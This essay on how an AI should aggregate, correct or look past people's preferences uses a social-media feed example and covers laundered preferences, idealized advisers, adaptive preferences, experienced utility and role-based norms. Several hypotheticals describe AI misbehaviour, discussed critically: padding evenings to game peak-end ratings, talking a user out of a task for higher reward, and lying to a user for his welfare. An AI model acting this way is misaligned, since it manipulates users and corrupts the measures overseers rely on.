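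Chang therefore asks which wants an impartial observer with equal concern for everyone would count. Such an observer would ignore wants that express unequal concern for other people, including those based on malice, nepotism or tribal loyalty. This excludes both Chloe's pleasure and Ana's favouritism for the same reason.

Chang also thinks that Dworkin excludes too much. Dworkin would discount a person's preference to consume very little so that others can have more, because it depends on a view about what others should have. By the same logic, a government should ignore the satisfaction that environmentalists get from recycling, treat their effort as a waste and try to reduce it. Chang would instead count people's moral views about how to live their own lives and exclude only their views about how others should live. Ana's wish to keep violent films out of her own feed would count, but her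 moral objection to Ben watching them would not. This is a clear improvement, since an AI shouldn't treat Ana's conscience as an obstacle to giving her what she wants.

Someone still has to decide which wants to exclude. Harsanyi admitted that he had no satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate. His list covers the obvious cases, but workers who resent an employer for cheating them don't seem antisocial. Chang points out that Dworkin's test, which looks more mechanical, depends on what counts as a good. Chloe enjoys seeing Ben mocked, and if that enjoyment is a good for her, her preference is personal and counts under the test. Dworkin needs a narrower definition of goods to exclude it, and choosing that definition takes moral judgement.

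An AI company could therefore impose its own moral views on millions of users while claiming only to tidy up their preferences. Goodin replies to worries about paternalism that laundering only disregards a demand, without forcing the person to do anything, and that most of his grounds for it appeal to the person's own preferences. He also relies on elections, since voters can remove officials who have ignored the wrong wants. The users of a feed usually have no such power over the company that runs it. But a company that counts every want also makes a moral decision, because it treats Ben's humiliation as a benefit if enough people enjoy it.

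Even a perfect rule would be hard to apply, because people have mixed motives. Dworkin's example is a white student who prefers white classmates. This preference is about the company the student keeps, but it often depends on contempt for Black people, and no practical test could separate the two. The town's AI would have the same trouble with Chloe, who may click on a post that mocks Ben out of malice, curiosity or concern for him. The AI might have to read her private messages to tell which, and it could still be wrong.

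Dworkin concluded that rights are a practical way to deal with external preferences. Votes, like clicks, don't separate people's motives, so a constitution can forbid in advance the kinds of decisions likely to depend on prejudice. A rule against showing posts that humiliate a resident would work the same way, and the AI could follow it without knowing why anyone clicks.

The feed example gives another reason to want such a rule. After the AI removes Chloe's malice, the Engaging feed still wins, and people still mock Ben. He may even help it win if he keeps clicking to see what they are writing about him. Laundering only keeps his humiliation from counting in the feed's favour.

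Goodin objects to relying on rights because they need a justification too. They can't be justified as protecting conduct that affects nobody else, since almost everything people do affects someone, and justifying them as protecting conduct that violates nobody's rights is circular. This is a fair criticism of one defence of rights, but it doesn't make rights useless. Goodin allows that output filters can be a second line of defence against anything that gets past the first. The town's AI could use both, giving no weight to malice where it can identify it and refusing to humiliate Ben whatever the total.

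## Laundered preferences: correcting ignorance, error and adaptation

Chloe knew what she was clicking on, but Ana and Ben are mistaken about their options. Ana opens the Engaging feed wrongly believing that she will stop after twenty minutes and that a short night won't affect her the next day. Ben wrongly thinks the other feeds leave out his friends' posts. An AI that corrected for these mistakes would keep Ana's and Ben's aims and work out which feed serves those aims. It would not be judging what they care about, whereas it did judge what Chloe cared about when it ignored her malice.

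Harsanyi had such cases in mind when he separated people's true, well-informed preferences from their manifest ones, which are the preferences their behaviour shows, including any based on mistakes. He accepted that people can want things that are bad for them, but thought this could only mean that what they want conflicts with their own deeper preferences. Ana is making a mistake because being rested matters more to her than what she will actually get from the evening.

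The table starts from the town's totals, excluding Chloe's malice, and then corrects one resident at a time. When she knows the facts, Ana gives Engaging a 5, Mixed a 7 and Quiet a 5. Ben gives them 5, 7 and 6.

| Wants that count | Engaging | Mixed | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except malice | 20 | 19 | 12 |
| The same, with Ana's beliefs corrected | 16 | 20 | 14 |
| The same, with Ana's and Ben's beliefs corrected | 13 | 20 | 16 |

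Mixed wins as soon as the AI corrects Ana's beliefs. If it corrected both residents' beliefs but still counted Chloe's malice, Engaging would score 17 and Mixed would still win. Quiet is better for Ana, but she prefers Mixed even when she knows the facts, because she cares about more than her own welfare.

### Therapy and advice

Philosophers have tried to define correction more exactly. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Adler (2016) describes it in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, people repeatedly and vividly picture the information relevant to their desires, and the desires that survive are rational. For example, someone who grew up poor may hoard money out of a fear that would fade if they kept picturing their savings. The test depends only on whether the information changes the desire, so nobody has to tell them what to want.

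Vivid information can also change desires for bad reasons. Allan Gibbard pointed out that if he kept picturing what was going on in everyone's digestive system, he might no longer want to eat in company, but that wouldn't show that the desire had been a mistake. Brandt could exclude such information as irrelevant, but he would then need a view about which facts are good reasons for wanting something, and the test was meant to work without such a view.

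Peter Railton's version relies on the advice a person would give themselves if fully informed. The adviser, A+, is an actual person, A, given full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, unlimited imagination and no faults in reasoning about means and ends. In Railton's version, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

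It matters that A+ gives advice rather than choosing for himself. An Ana with perfect self-control could open the Engaging feed, read for twenty minutes and go to bed. But she knows the actual Ana won't stop, so she would advise the actual Ana to pick Mixed. An AI that copied what the ideal Ana would do might give the actual Ana the feed that keeps her up.

### Using only the choices people make

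Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, work with the actual Ana's choices rather than those of an imagined ideal Ana. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect her choice but that a planner would not treat as relevant, such as the order of the options or the time of the decision. Option *x* is then better for her than option *y* if, in all the situations that count, she never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

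Suppose the town's app sometimes labels the Engaging feed "Popular" and sometimes "Endless", and Ana chooses as follows.

| Feeds on offer | Ana's choice under "Popular" | Ana's choice under "Endless" |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging and Mixed | Engaging | Mixed |
| Engaging and Quiet | Engaging | Engaging |
| Mixed and Quiet | Mixed | Mixed |
| All three | Engaging | Mixed |

Ana never picks Quiet when either of the other feeds is available, so both rank above Quiet. But her choice between Engaging and Mixed depends on which label is used, so the rule doesn't rank those two. An AI that followed the rule could rule out Quiet but would need some other reason to choose between Engaging and Mixed.

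Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking has no cycles, and that every other rule that never overrules a choice leaves more pairs unranked. To rank more pairs, the planner has to discard some of the choices. They think this is legitimate when a person has misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. We don't infer from this that the visitors don't mind being hit by a car. If Ana took "Popular" to mean that the other feeds would hide her friends' posts, the AI could discard what she chose under that label, and Mixed would then rank above Engaging. If she understood both labels and they merely put her in different moods, the AI would keep all her choices and still be unable to rank Mixed against Engaging.

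Asking Ana which of her choices should count may not help either. Suppose in the morning she chooses Mixed for the coming night, and at midnight she chooses Engaging. Some people would trust the morning choice because she made it calmly, and others the midnight choice because only then could she fully appreciate the pleasure at stake. If the AI asks her beforehand which to follow, her answer is one more choice made in advance, and the dispute is over whether to trust such choices.

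Many defenders of free choice would welcome the rule's modesty. But a planner who never overrules the choices that count can't discover that someone consistently chooses badly, and the rule ranks Quiet last even though it is the best of the three feeds for Ana's welfare.

### Is there a rational self beneath the errors?

Other economists try to recover a complete set of hidden preferences by working out what a person would have chosen with full attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists describe the shell's biases and lapses of attention in detail, but don't explain how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

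The critics cite an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Students who could choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others received the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it, and their median was $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same things, so it seems irrational for the framing to more than double the mug's value. But the results don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

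Better reasoning might not remove such effects either. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but is otherwise like an ordinary customer in a cafeteria. The ordinary customer is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner might be too. If he likes cake and fruit about equally, seeing the cake first could settle his choice without any error in his reasoning.

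*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On a structural account, an AI can notice that Ana's plan to scroll doesn't fit with her wish to be rested without supposing that a wiser Ana is hidden inside her. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't settle the price of the mug, since a student could become consistent by adopting either figure.

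A better defence is to correct less. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. For instance, when competing companies sell identical energy, customers who fail to find the cheapest tariff are plausibly making a mistake, because anybody can check the prices and the customers would rather pay less. Ana's false belief about her sleep is similar, because the AI can check it against her record and she already wants to be rested. There may be no fact about whether the corrected Ana would give Mixed a 7 or a 6, but Mixed leads by 4 points, so a one-point difference wouldn't change the choice.

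### How much should the ideal self know?

To compare all the lives open to Ana, Railton's advisor, A+, would have to know what living each of them is like. David Sobel's "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) argues that nobody could put all this knowledge together. What an Amish woman's life is like for her depends partly on her never having lived any other way, so an advisor who remembers a hundred other lives can't experience it as she does. The advisor could forget each life before trying the next and get all the memories back at the end. But she would then have a hundred judgments, each made while living a different life, and no obvious way to combine them.

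Sobel also worried that the advisor, being used to perfect knowledge, might regard an ordinary person's life much as most people regard life after a severe brain injury, and might conclude that the person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati questioned the fully informed advisor's authority in a 1995 paper, "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good". What people take from information depends on their temperament and concerns, and becoming fully informed would change both. Suppose the fully informed Ana finds her old friends dull and advises the actual Ana to drop them. The actual Ana could reasonably ask why she should listen to somebody with so little in common with her. It doesn't help much that the fully informed Ana is giving advice rather than choosing for herself, since her advice still depends on what she cares about.

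To fix this, Rosati later suggested that the ideal conditions must be ones whose results the actual person would care about when thinking reasonably well by ordinary standards. A calm and rested Ana therefore has a say in which corrections count. She would presumably accept a correction about her sleep, but she might well refuse to defer to a self who had lived a hundred other lives. The drawback is that the AI can't correct a mistake if Ana, on reflection, rejects the kind of correction needed.

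### Extrapolating the wishes of humanity

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies this kind of correction to everyone at once. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A doesn't help him, and it is easy to see that he would want box B if he knew where the diamond was.

For humanity, an AI would correct people's knowledge and reasoning in the same way, but it would also ask what they would want if they "were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. Harsanyi's list of corrections does not include this wish to be a better person. Fred may know all the facts and still have desires he hopes to outgrow, and the AI would take that hope into account. It would also extrapolate people only in ways they would want, which resembles Rosati's repair.

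Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the actual person. In the box example, the distance is short because Fred would agree as soon as he heard where the diamond was. At a long distance, he would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks people should use only short distances with each other. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He would let an AI use longer distances, but it would need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely instead of guessing.

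He intended this procedure to be temporary. The AI would use it to find out what people would want to replace it with. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the aim as new code with the most coherent support among the views the whole species might settle on after reflection.

The plan works only if people's corrected wishes agree to some extent. The philosopher Michael Smith argued that fully rational people must agree, because a desire is justified only if other people could also see the justification. Adler replies that people can know all the facts, reason well and still appeal to different values. His example is Sarah, who sets aside her own position in society and favours much higher taxes, even if they substantially reduce total well-being, because equality fits the values she has always held. An equally impartial and well-informed person with a different upbringing could disagree with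 her.

Adler then asks how to combine the moral rankings of idealized people who might disagree in any way. He assumes that everyone's ranking counts equally and that the comparison of two options depends only on how people rank those two. He also assumes that an option is better if everyone strictly prefers it, and at least as good if everyone finds it at least as good. With more than two options, the only rule that meets all these conditions counts *x* as at least as good as *y* exactly when every person does. If one person strictly prefers *y* while the rest prefer *x*, neither option is better, and they are not equally good either.

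Majority voting avoids this result only if the possible disagreements are limited. Suppose the idealized Ana ranks Mixed first, then Quiet, then Engaging. Ben ranks Quiet first, then Engaging, then Mixed, and Chloe ranks Engaging first, then Mixed, then Quiet. Mixed then beats Quiet, Quiet beats Engaging, and Engaging beats Mixed, each by two votes to one.

Yudkowsky may be able to avoid this problem, because he also counts how strongly people hold their wishes. A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. But Adler doubts that moral preferences have the kind of strength this requires. It makes sense to say that curing Ron's headaches would improve his life more than a bigger television would, but it would be strange to say that he should give to Oxfam rather than Greenpeace because that would make a bigger difference to his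 "moral satisfaction".

Adler accepts such comparisons of well-being, so his result still allows the town's AI to add up what residents want for their own evenings. The result applies when the AI has to combine their idealized views about how the town should be run. Yudkowsky's AI could leave such a question open and wait, but the town's AI can't always wait for residents to agree, because it has to show them some feed when they open the app.

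### Wanting little because little was available

People can also want too little without being wrong about any fact. In the fable that gave Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* its title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that unintentionally shrink to fit what is available. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics did.

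Amartya Sen argued that long deprivation teaches people to take pleasure in small mercies and to stop hoping for what they don't expect to get. He cited a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows in the region tended to be especially deprived. An AI that assigned doctors according to these answers would have sent most of the doctors to the widowers.

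Ignorance explains some of these cases. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh without reliable clean water who did not think of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme informed them. But it also describes Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln while men moved on to lighter and better-paid work, and who accepted this as the way things were. Jayamma could see how the kiln treated men, so telling her about it would have corrected nothing. Similarly, after years of mockery, Ben may have stopped wanting a feed on which people treat him decently, and his corrected score of 7 for Mixed could partly reflect his low expectations.

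Under Elster's own test, necessity has not shaped a person's want to do something if they are free either to do it or not to. This test seems too generous, because a want can outlast the conditions that produced it. Ben might go on expecting little for years after the mockery stopped. But an AI shouldn't discount every want that began as an adjustment. Someone who loses their sight and turns from painting to music has adapted to having fewer options, and treating their love of music as an error would be insulting.

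Serene Khader offers a more careful test in her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. She warns against assuming that deprived people can't choose for themselves. A woman who lets her husband eat first may be keeping the goodwill she depends on, and might eat more if she had less to lose by doing so. Khader treats a preference as inappropriately adaptive only if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and likely to change under better ones. She also wants outsiders to deliberate with the people concerned before judging their preferences inappropriately adaptive.

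This is the most promising answer to adaptation, partly because experience can prove the diagnosis wrong. If Ben spends a few months on a feed where people treat him well and still wants no more than he did before, the AI should doubt that he had merely adapted. But people also get used to the Engaging feed, and after a few months Ana may want it more. To trust Ben's new wants but not Ana's, the AI needs a view about which conditions are good for people. Khader builds such a view into her test by referring to flourishing, and correcting Ana's and Ben's beliefs would not supply it.

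## The case for serving welfare directly

If an AI must know what is good for people before it can tell which of their wants to trust, it could aim at that good directly. In the town, it would choose the Quiet feed, which has the highest welfare total, even though all three residents prefer Mixed when they know the facts.

Most people who think an AI should give Ana what she wants expect her to benefit from it. On Hausman's view, her wants matter as evidence of what is good for her, so an AI with better evidence should rely on that evidence instead. Welfare also explains which mistakes are worth correcting. Ana no doubt has many false beliefs, but the one about short nights matters because it spoils her days. And Parfit's example of the craving drug suggests that getting what one wants has little value if nothing else good comes of it.

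### Choices and experiences

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which economists infer from choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. In the paper's example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. An AI that learned only from his choices would have no reason to throw away the one that shocks him.

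People with normal memories can make similar choices. In one experiment, 32 subjects held a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenter slowly warmed the water to 15°C, which still hurt. When the subjects had to repeat one of the trials, 69 per cent chose the longer one.

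Kahneman and his co-authors explain this by the peak-end rule, under which people remember an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its end. Most subjects felt less pain as the water warmed, with their average falling from 8.5 after 60 seconds to 4.4 after 90, on a scale from 0 to 14. If their pain peaked at 8.5, the rule predicts a remembered pain of 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45 for the long one, even though the long trial included all the pain of the short one and more.

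Someone who favours laundered preferences could reply that these subjects made a mistake that better information would correct. People who compare written descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always pick the short one. But an observer who saw only the subjects' choices would conclude that they preferred the long trial, and would need a record of their pain to discover the mistake.

To judge a whole episode, Kahneman and colleagues propose adding up its moments. They assume that neutral time changes nothing, that improving a moment never makes the whole worse, and that replacing one part with a better part makes the whole better. Given some technical assumptions, they prove that the total must then be

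*U* = ∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*,

where *u*(*t*) is how the person feels at time *t*, and *v* is a function that never falls as *u* rises and gives neutral moments a value of 0.

Suppose Ana spends three hours on the Engaging feed at +2 an hour and then feels tired for ten hours at −1 an hour. Her total is 6 − 10 = −4. With the Quiet feed, she gets one hour at +2, goes to bed and feels neutral the next day, for a total of 2. At midnight she may care less about tomorrow than about tonight, but the formula gives both the same weight. It also ignores the order of events. This is harder to accept, since many people would rather have a life that gets better than one with the same moments in reverse.

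Experienced utility may also be easier to compare between people than preferences are. A preference-based utility function has an arbitrary zero point, but "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" is a natural zero, like "neither hot nor cold". In a study of colonoscopy patients, an observer estimated each patient's discomfort every minute, and the peak-end average of these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations. This suggests that people use similar scales, though it can't prove that two people who give the same rating feel the same.

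None of this shows that welfare is the same as feeling good. Kahneman and his co-authors say their analysis applies only where a separate value judgement makes experience the relevant standard. They also do not endorse paternalism, though they reject one common argument against it, that people generally know what is good for them.

### Wanting without liking

Neuroscientists have found a more direct separation between what people pursue and what they enjoy. In the 1980s, most thought the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024) that this theory fitted addiction poorly. Addictive drugs can make the dopamine system more sensitive, so if dopamine produced pleasure, addicts would enjoy their drugs more and could get by on less.

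Berridge began to doubt the theory after experiments that measured animals' immediate reactions to tastes. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015) reports that raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it, but that manipulating dopamine does not reliably change their signs of pleasure. Similarly, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) reports that blocking dopamine or reducing its release lowered people's reports of wanting more of a food or drug, but not their ratings of how much they liked it.

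In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge attributes liking to a small, fragile brain circuit and wanting to a much larger and more robust one. He suggests this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. If he is right, an AI that learned only from what people pursue could keep supplying things they hardly enjoy.

But according to the 2025 review, wanting normally follows how rewarding something is, and the two often separate because of addiction or artificial interference with dopamine. These experiments used food and drugs, so they don't establish that Ana scrolls without enjoying it. "Wanting" here also means a pull towards a reward, which a person may feel and wish they didn't. The findings are therefore a good reason to distrust clicks, but a weaker reason to distrust what people want on reflection.

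### Choosing against happiness

People might also choose something even though they expect another option to make them happier. To find out how often this happens, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues surveyed 2,699 people for *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012): 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative US sample, and 633 Cornell students. They wrote 13 scenarios, each with two options. Most respondents said which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life, while some answered only one of these questions.

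One scenario offered a choice between a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and only 6 hours of sleep. The table shows responses from people who answered both questions, excluding students who expected to be equally happy in either job.

| Sample | Would choose the happier option | Expected sleep to be happier, chose money | Expected money to be happier, chose sleep |
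|---|---|---|---|
| Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| National sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell students | 75% | 23% | 1% |

Across all the scenarios, choices matched predicted happiness or satisfaction 83 per cent of the time. But in all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Only 5 per cent of the students went against their own prediction when choosing between an apple and an orange, whereas 35 per cent would choose the more practical career even though they expected to be happier following their interests.

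The students also rated how each option would affect 11 other aspects of their lives. Predicted happiness alone accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in their choices, and adding the other aspects raised this to 41 per cent. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status added the most. The other aspects mattered more in the career scenario, where adding them raised the figure from 24 to 37 per cent.

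The choices were hypothetical, and people predicted their happiness rather than experiencing it. Asking the same person both questions may also have exaggerated the gap between the answers, which averaged 10.8 percentage points, compared with 7.4 when separate groups answered the two questions. Weak self-control doesn't seem to explain the main result, because aspects of life other than happiness still mattered when Benjamin and colleagues analyzed what people would want themselves to choose instead of what they would choose.

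For *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), the same four economists studied a real decision by surveying 561 US medical students who had just ranked the hospital programmes where they hoped to train for the next three to seven years. The students had thought about the decision for months, and the matching system gave them little reason to misreport their preferences. A programme's prestige and how well it suited their partner mattered more in their rankings than in their predictions of their own happiness.

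UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* asks whether such choices are mistakes or whether scientists have misread what people want. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues argue that the choices are mistakes, because people give too much weight to things they can count, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel. Only 7 per cent of the Cornell students thought any choices they had made against their own happiness were mistakes, and 23 per cent expected to regret them. This is weak evidence against Hsee's view, since people who make this mistake may not notice it.

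A student who moves to a less enjoyable hospital for her partner's sake is not necessarily confused. A hedonist would say she has given up some of her own welfare for someone else. On an objective list theory, the relationship may be part of what makes her life go well, so she may not have given up any welfare. The surveys therefore count more against an AI that maximizes happiness than against one that serves welfare in a broader sense. They also suggest that the happiness maximizer would go wrong most often on big decisions, where people have the most reason to object.

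### Proposals for AI systems

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) apply the case for welfare to AI assistants in *Positive Alignment*. They argue that most alignment research focuses on preventing harm, much as psychology used to focus on illness. They want systems that remain safe and also support human flourishing, in ways that vary between cultures and that users define for themselves. They compare such a system to a good doctor or lawyer, who does more than follow instructions but leaves the final decision to the client.

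They contrast "consented guidance" with "technocratic imposition". If Ana asks the town's AI to keep her to an eleven o'clock bedtime, closing the Engaging feed at eleven is consented guidance. It is technocratic imposition if the company picks the bedtime, because the company is then imposing its own idea of a good life.

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest training such systems on records of long relationships with users rather than single replies, and giving them memories that separate people's impulsive requests from their long-term projects. They would judge an assistant partly by whether it helps someone finish a task while teaching them to do it alone next time. Existing tests of flourishing can't measure this because they mostly score the answer to a single question. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained this way improves its users' lives.

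Letting users define flourishing also brings the proposal close to serving their reflective preferences. The difference would matter if the AI thought Ana's own definition was bad for her. *Positive Alignment* raises but does not answer the question of when a system may resist a user's preferences for the sake of their long-term flourishing.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use "alignment myopia" to mean training that focuses on people's immediate preferences and pays too little attention to later consequences. They review research on four parts of well-being: thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. In each, an assistant can help now and do harm later. For example, it can finish a student's work while the student fails to learn the skill, or comfort a lonely person who then finds other people harder to put up with.

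Some of this rests on evidence. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made the doctors more productive at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. Other findings are that AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate social network, and that workers who keep control of the main ideas can still feel that the work is their own. Many of the wider predictions, such as a weaker "social fabric", are more speculative.

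The link to training is also less certain than the harms themselves. Denton and her co-authors say that current alignment methods are not the only cause, and that it is hard to trace an outcome to a model's behaviour when so much else affects a user's life. A doctor who delegates work to an AI might lose skills no matter how its developers trained it. Their more modest claim is convincing. A rating given today can't reflect a skill lost next year, so training on such ratings doesn't directly reward a model for protecting the skill. Their remedy, training on signals collected over months or years, is still a proposal.

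### Choosing a measure of welfare

An AI that serves welfare has to measure it, and the measures disagree. Among the Denver patients, choices went against predicted life satisfaction 11 per cent of the time and against predicted happiness 17 per cent of the time. Among the medical students, life satisfaction also matched choices more closely than happiness did. An index combining several questions reflected the students' trade-offs no more reliably than a single question about life satisfaction, even though the economists had chosen the index's weights to predict those choices. An AI also can't use closeness to choice to decide which measure is the best guide to welfare, unless it assumes that people choose what is good for them.

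One reply is that an AI often needs only a rough comparison. If Ana's sleep, mood and life satisfaction all improve on the Quiet feed, the AI can rank Quiet above Engaging without deciding how much each measure matters. The shocking toaster is worse on any plausible theory of welfare. When the measures conflict, the AI can tell Ana about the conflict instead of hiding it in a total. This approach would leave many questions unanswered, including some of the most important ones in people's lives, but measuring wants raises the same problem when clicks and survey answers disagree.

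Stopping an AI from exploiting the measure is harder. Suppose the town's AI maximizes the rating that residents give their evening. By the peak-end rule, it could improve a miserable evening's rating by adding ten slightly less miserable minutes. A similar change worked in an experiment with 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute, which was uncomfortable but, for many, less painful than what came before. The patients who got the extra minute remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. The researchers hoped this would make patients more willing to return for another examination, but a feed could use the same technique just to raise its score.

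Measuring Ana's mood every minute would prevent that trick, but the AI might then keep her mildly amused all day while she achieved nothing she cared about. *Positive Alignment* warns that optimizing a single proxy such as happiness or productivity can distort the life it is meant to improve, because good lives may include struggle and even suffering. Adding measures helps only up to a point, since their weighted total is still a single number the AI can exploit. It would be safer to forbid the AI from making any important measure much worse, and to have people check regularly whether the measures still track what they care about. This would limit the harm from inaccurate measures, though the AI would also do less good when the measures were accurate.

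Someone also has to choose the measures. Benjamin and colleagues suggest building a well-being index by estimating how much weight people's choices give to happiness, purpose, family and so on. This would keep experts from imposing their own weights, but it would make people's choices the standard again. If many students choose prestige over happiness, prestige will get a large weight in the index, whether or not it is a large part of a good life.

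Letting each person choose what to measure keeps more of the welfare view. Ana might decide that her sleep, friendships and progress at the piano are what count. The AI would then judge each feed by evidence of how she fares on those measures when she uses it, instead of asking which feed she wants. This is probably the best version of the proposal for someone in Ana's position.

Serving a person's own definition of a good life works less well for Jayamma, the brick carrier who had come to accept her lot. Her definition might include very little, so an AI that served it could leave her carrying bricks at the kiln. To do better, the AI would need a standard that somebody else had helped to write.

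## The case for roles, shared norms and public decision

If someone must help write the standard by which an AI judges Jayamma's life, it matters who they are and who appointed them. Some researchers think the AI shouldn't score her life at all. A good librarian finds Ana the book she asks for, mentions a better one, doesn't tell Ben what she borrowed, and closes at the hour the town has set. The librarian is following the rules of a role, which the people served accept or could accept, rather than trying to maximize what Ana wants or how well her life goes. On this view, an AI should also act within a role, under rules that the people it affects could accept.

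### Objections to maximizing

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue for this view in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They dispute four assumptions: that people roughly maximize a utility function; that rational agents, including AI systems, should maximize expected utility; that aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences; and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences. They think most work on alignment relies on at least two of these.

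Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires that a person can compare any two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that some values can't be measured on one scale. A student torn between music and medicine may prefer neither without being indifferent, since a slightly higher salary in medicine wouldn't settle the choice.

Defenders of the theorem answer that people with such gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Suppose Ben can't rank a concert against a football match, and adding £5 to either wouldn't settle it. He has a concert ticket and £5. He swaps both for a football ticket, then swaps that for a concert ticket. Neither swap was for something he liked less, but he has lost £5. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that Ben can avoid the loss by refusing any option he likes less than one he has already turned down. He turned down the concert with £5, so he would refuse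 the concert without it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a rational agent may leave some options unranked. An AI that ranked them anyway might steer the student into music before she had made up her mind.

They also object that for many utility functions no computer could find the best action in a reasonable time, and that expected utility theory predicts little, since even an agent that does nothing maximizes some utility function. Above all, the theory doesn't determine which preferences are worth satisfying. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats preferences as the final standard, but less serious for someone who wants to maximize welfare, because they have a separate account of what is good and use expected utility only to handle risk. Welfare maximizers have more trouble dismissing the gaps in people's rankings, since the town's welfare totals also put everything on one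 scale.

Maximizing can be dangerous too. Suppose an assistant's total utility is

*U* = Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *c*ₜ),

where *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, *c*ₜ is the task the user has set, and *R* is the reward. If checking spelling earns 9 and preparing a tax return earns 4, the assistant gains 5 by talking Ana out of doing her taxes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an AI that ranks outcomes only within the same sequence of tasks, so that it has no reason to prefer one sequence to another. They admit that it is unclear how to build this into large systems.

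### What a good assistant does

AI developers often ask raters to judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they want it for themselves. A dog show judge likewise rates a terrier against the standard for terriers, without wanting to own it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer that much of what developers call training on preferences is training on the norms of a role, with the ratings as evidence of what those norms require. This account fits paid raters who follow guidelines, but not the "love" reactions that Meta AI's users gave to friendly farewells.

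They propose that a general-purpose AI assistant follow the norms of a good human assistant. Under these norms, the AI admits that it is unsure what the user values. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets the user's values change through reflection and experience but doesn't manipulate them, and it refuses to harm other people on the user's behalf.

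A utilitarian could accept all these norms as a practical way to do good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish the procedure an AI follows from the standard that makes its actions right. The disagreement is about cases where breaking a norm would do more good. Suppose the town's AI could get Ben to sleep earlier by telling him, falsely, that his friends had gone offline. A pure welfare maximizer would lie if it were certain that he would never find out and would be better off. Most people would probably prefer an assistant whose role kept it from lying even then.

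### Agreement in place of a total

Harsanyi's theorem is the main formal argument for adding up people's preferences. Suppose that the residents' preferences and the AI's all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that the AI prefers one option to another whenever every resident does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

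*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*).

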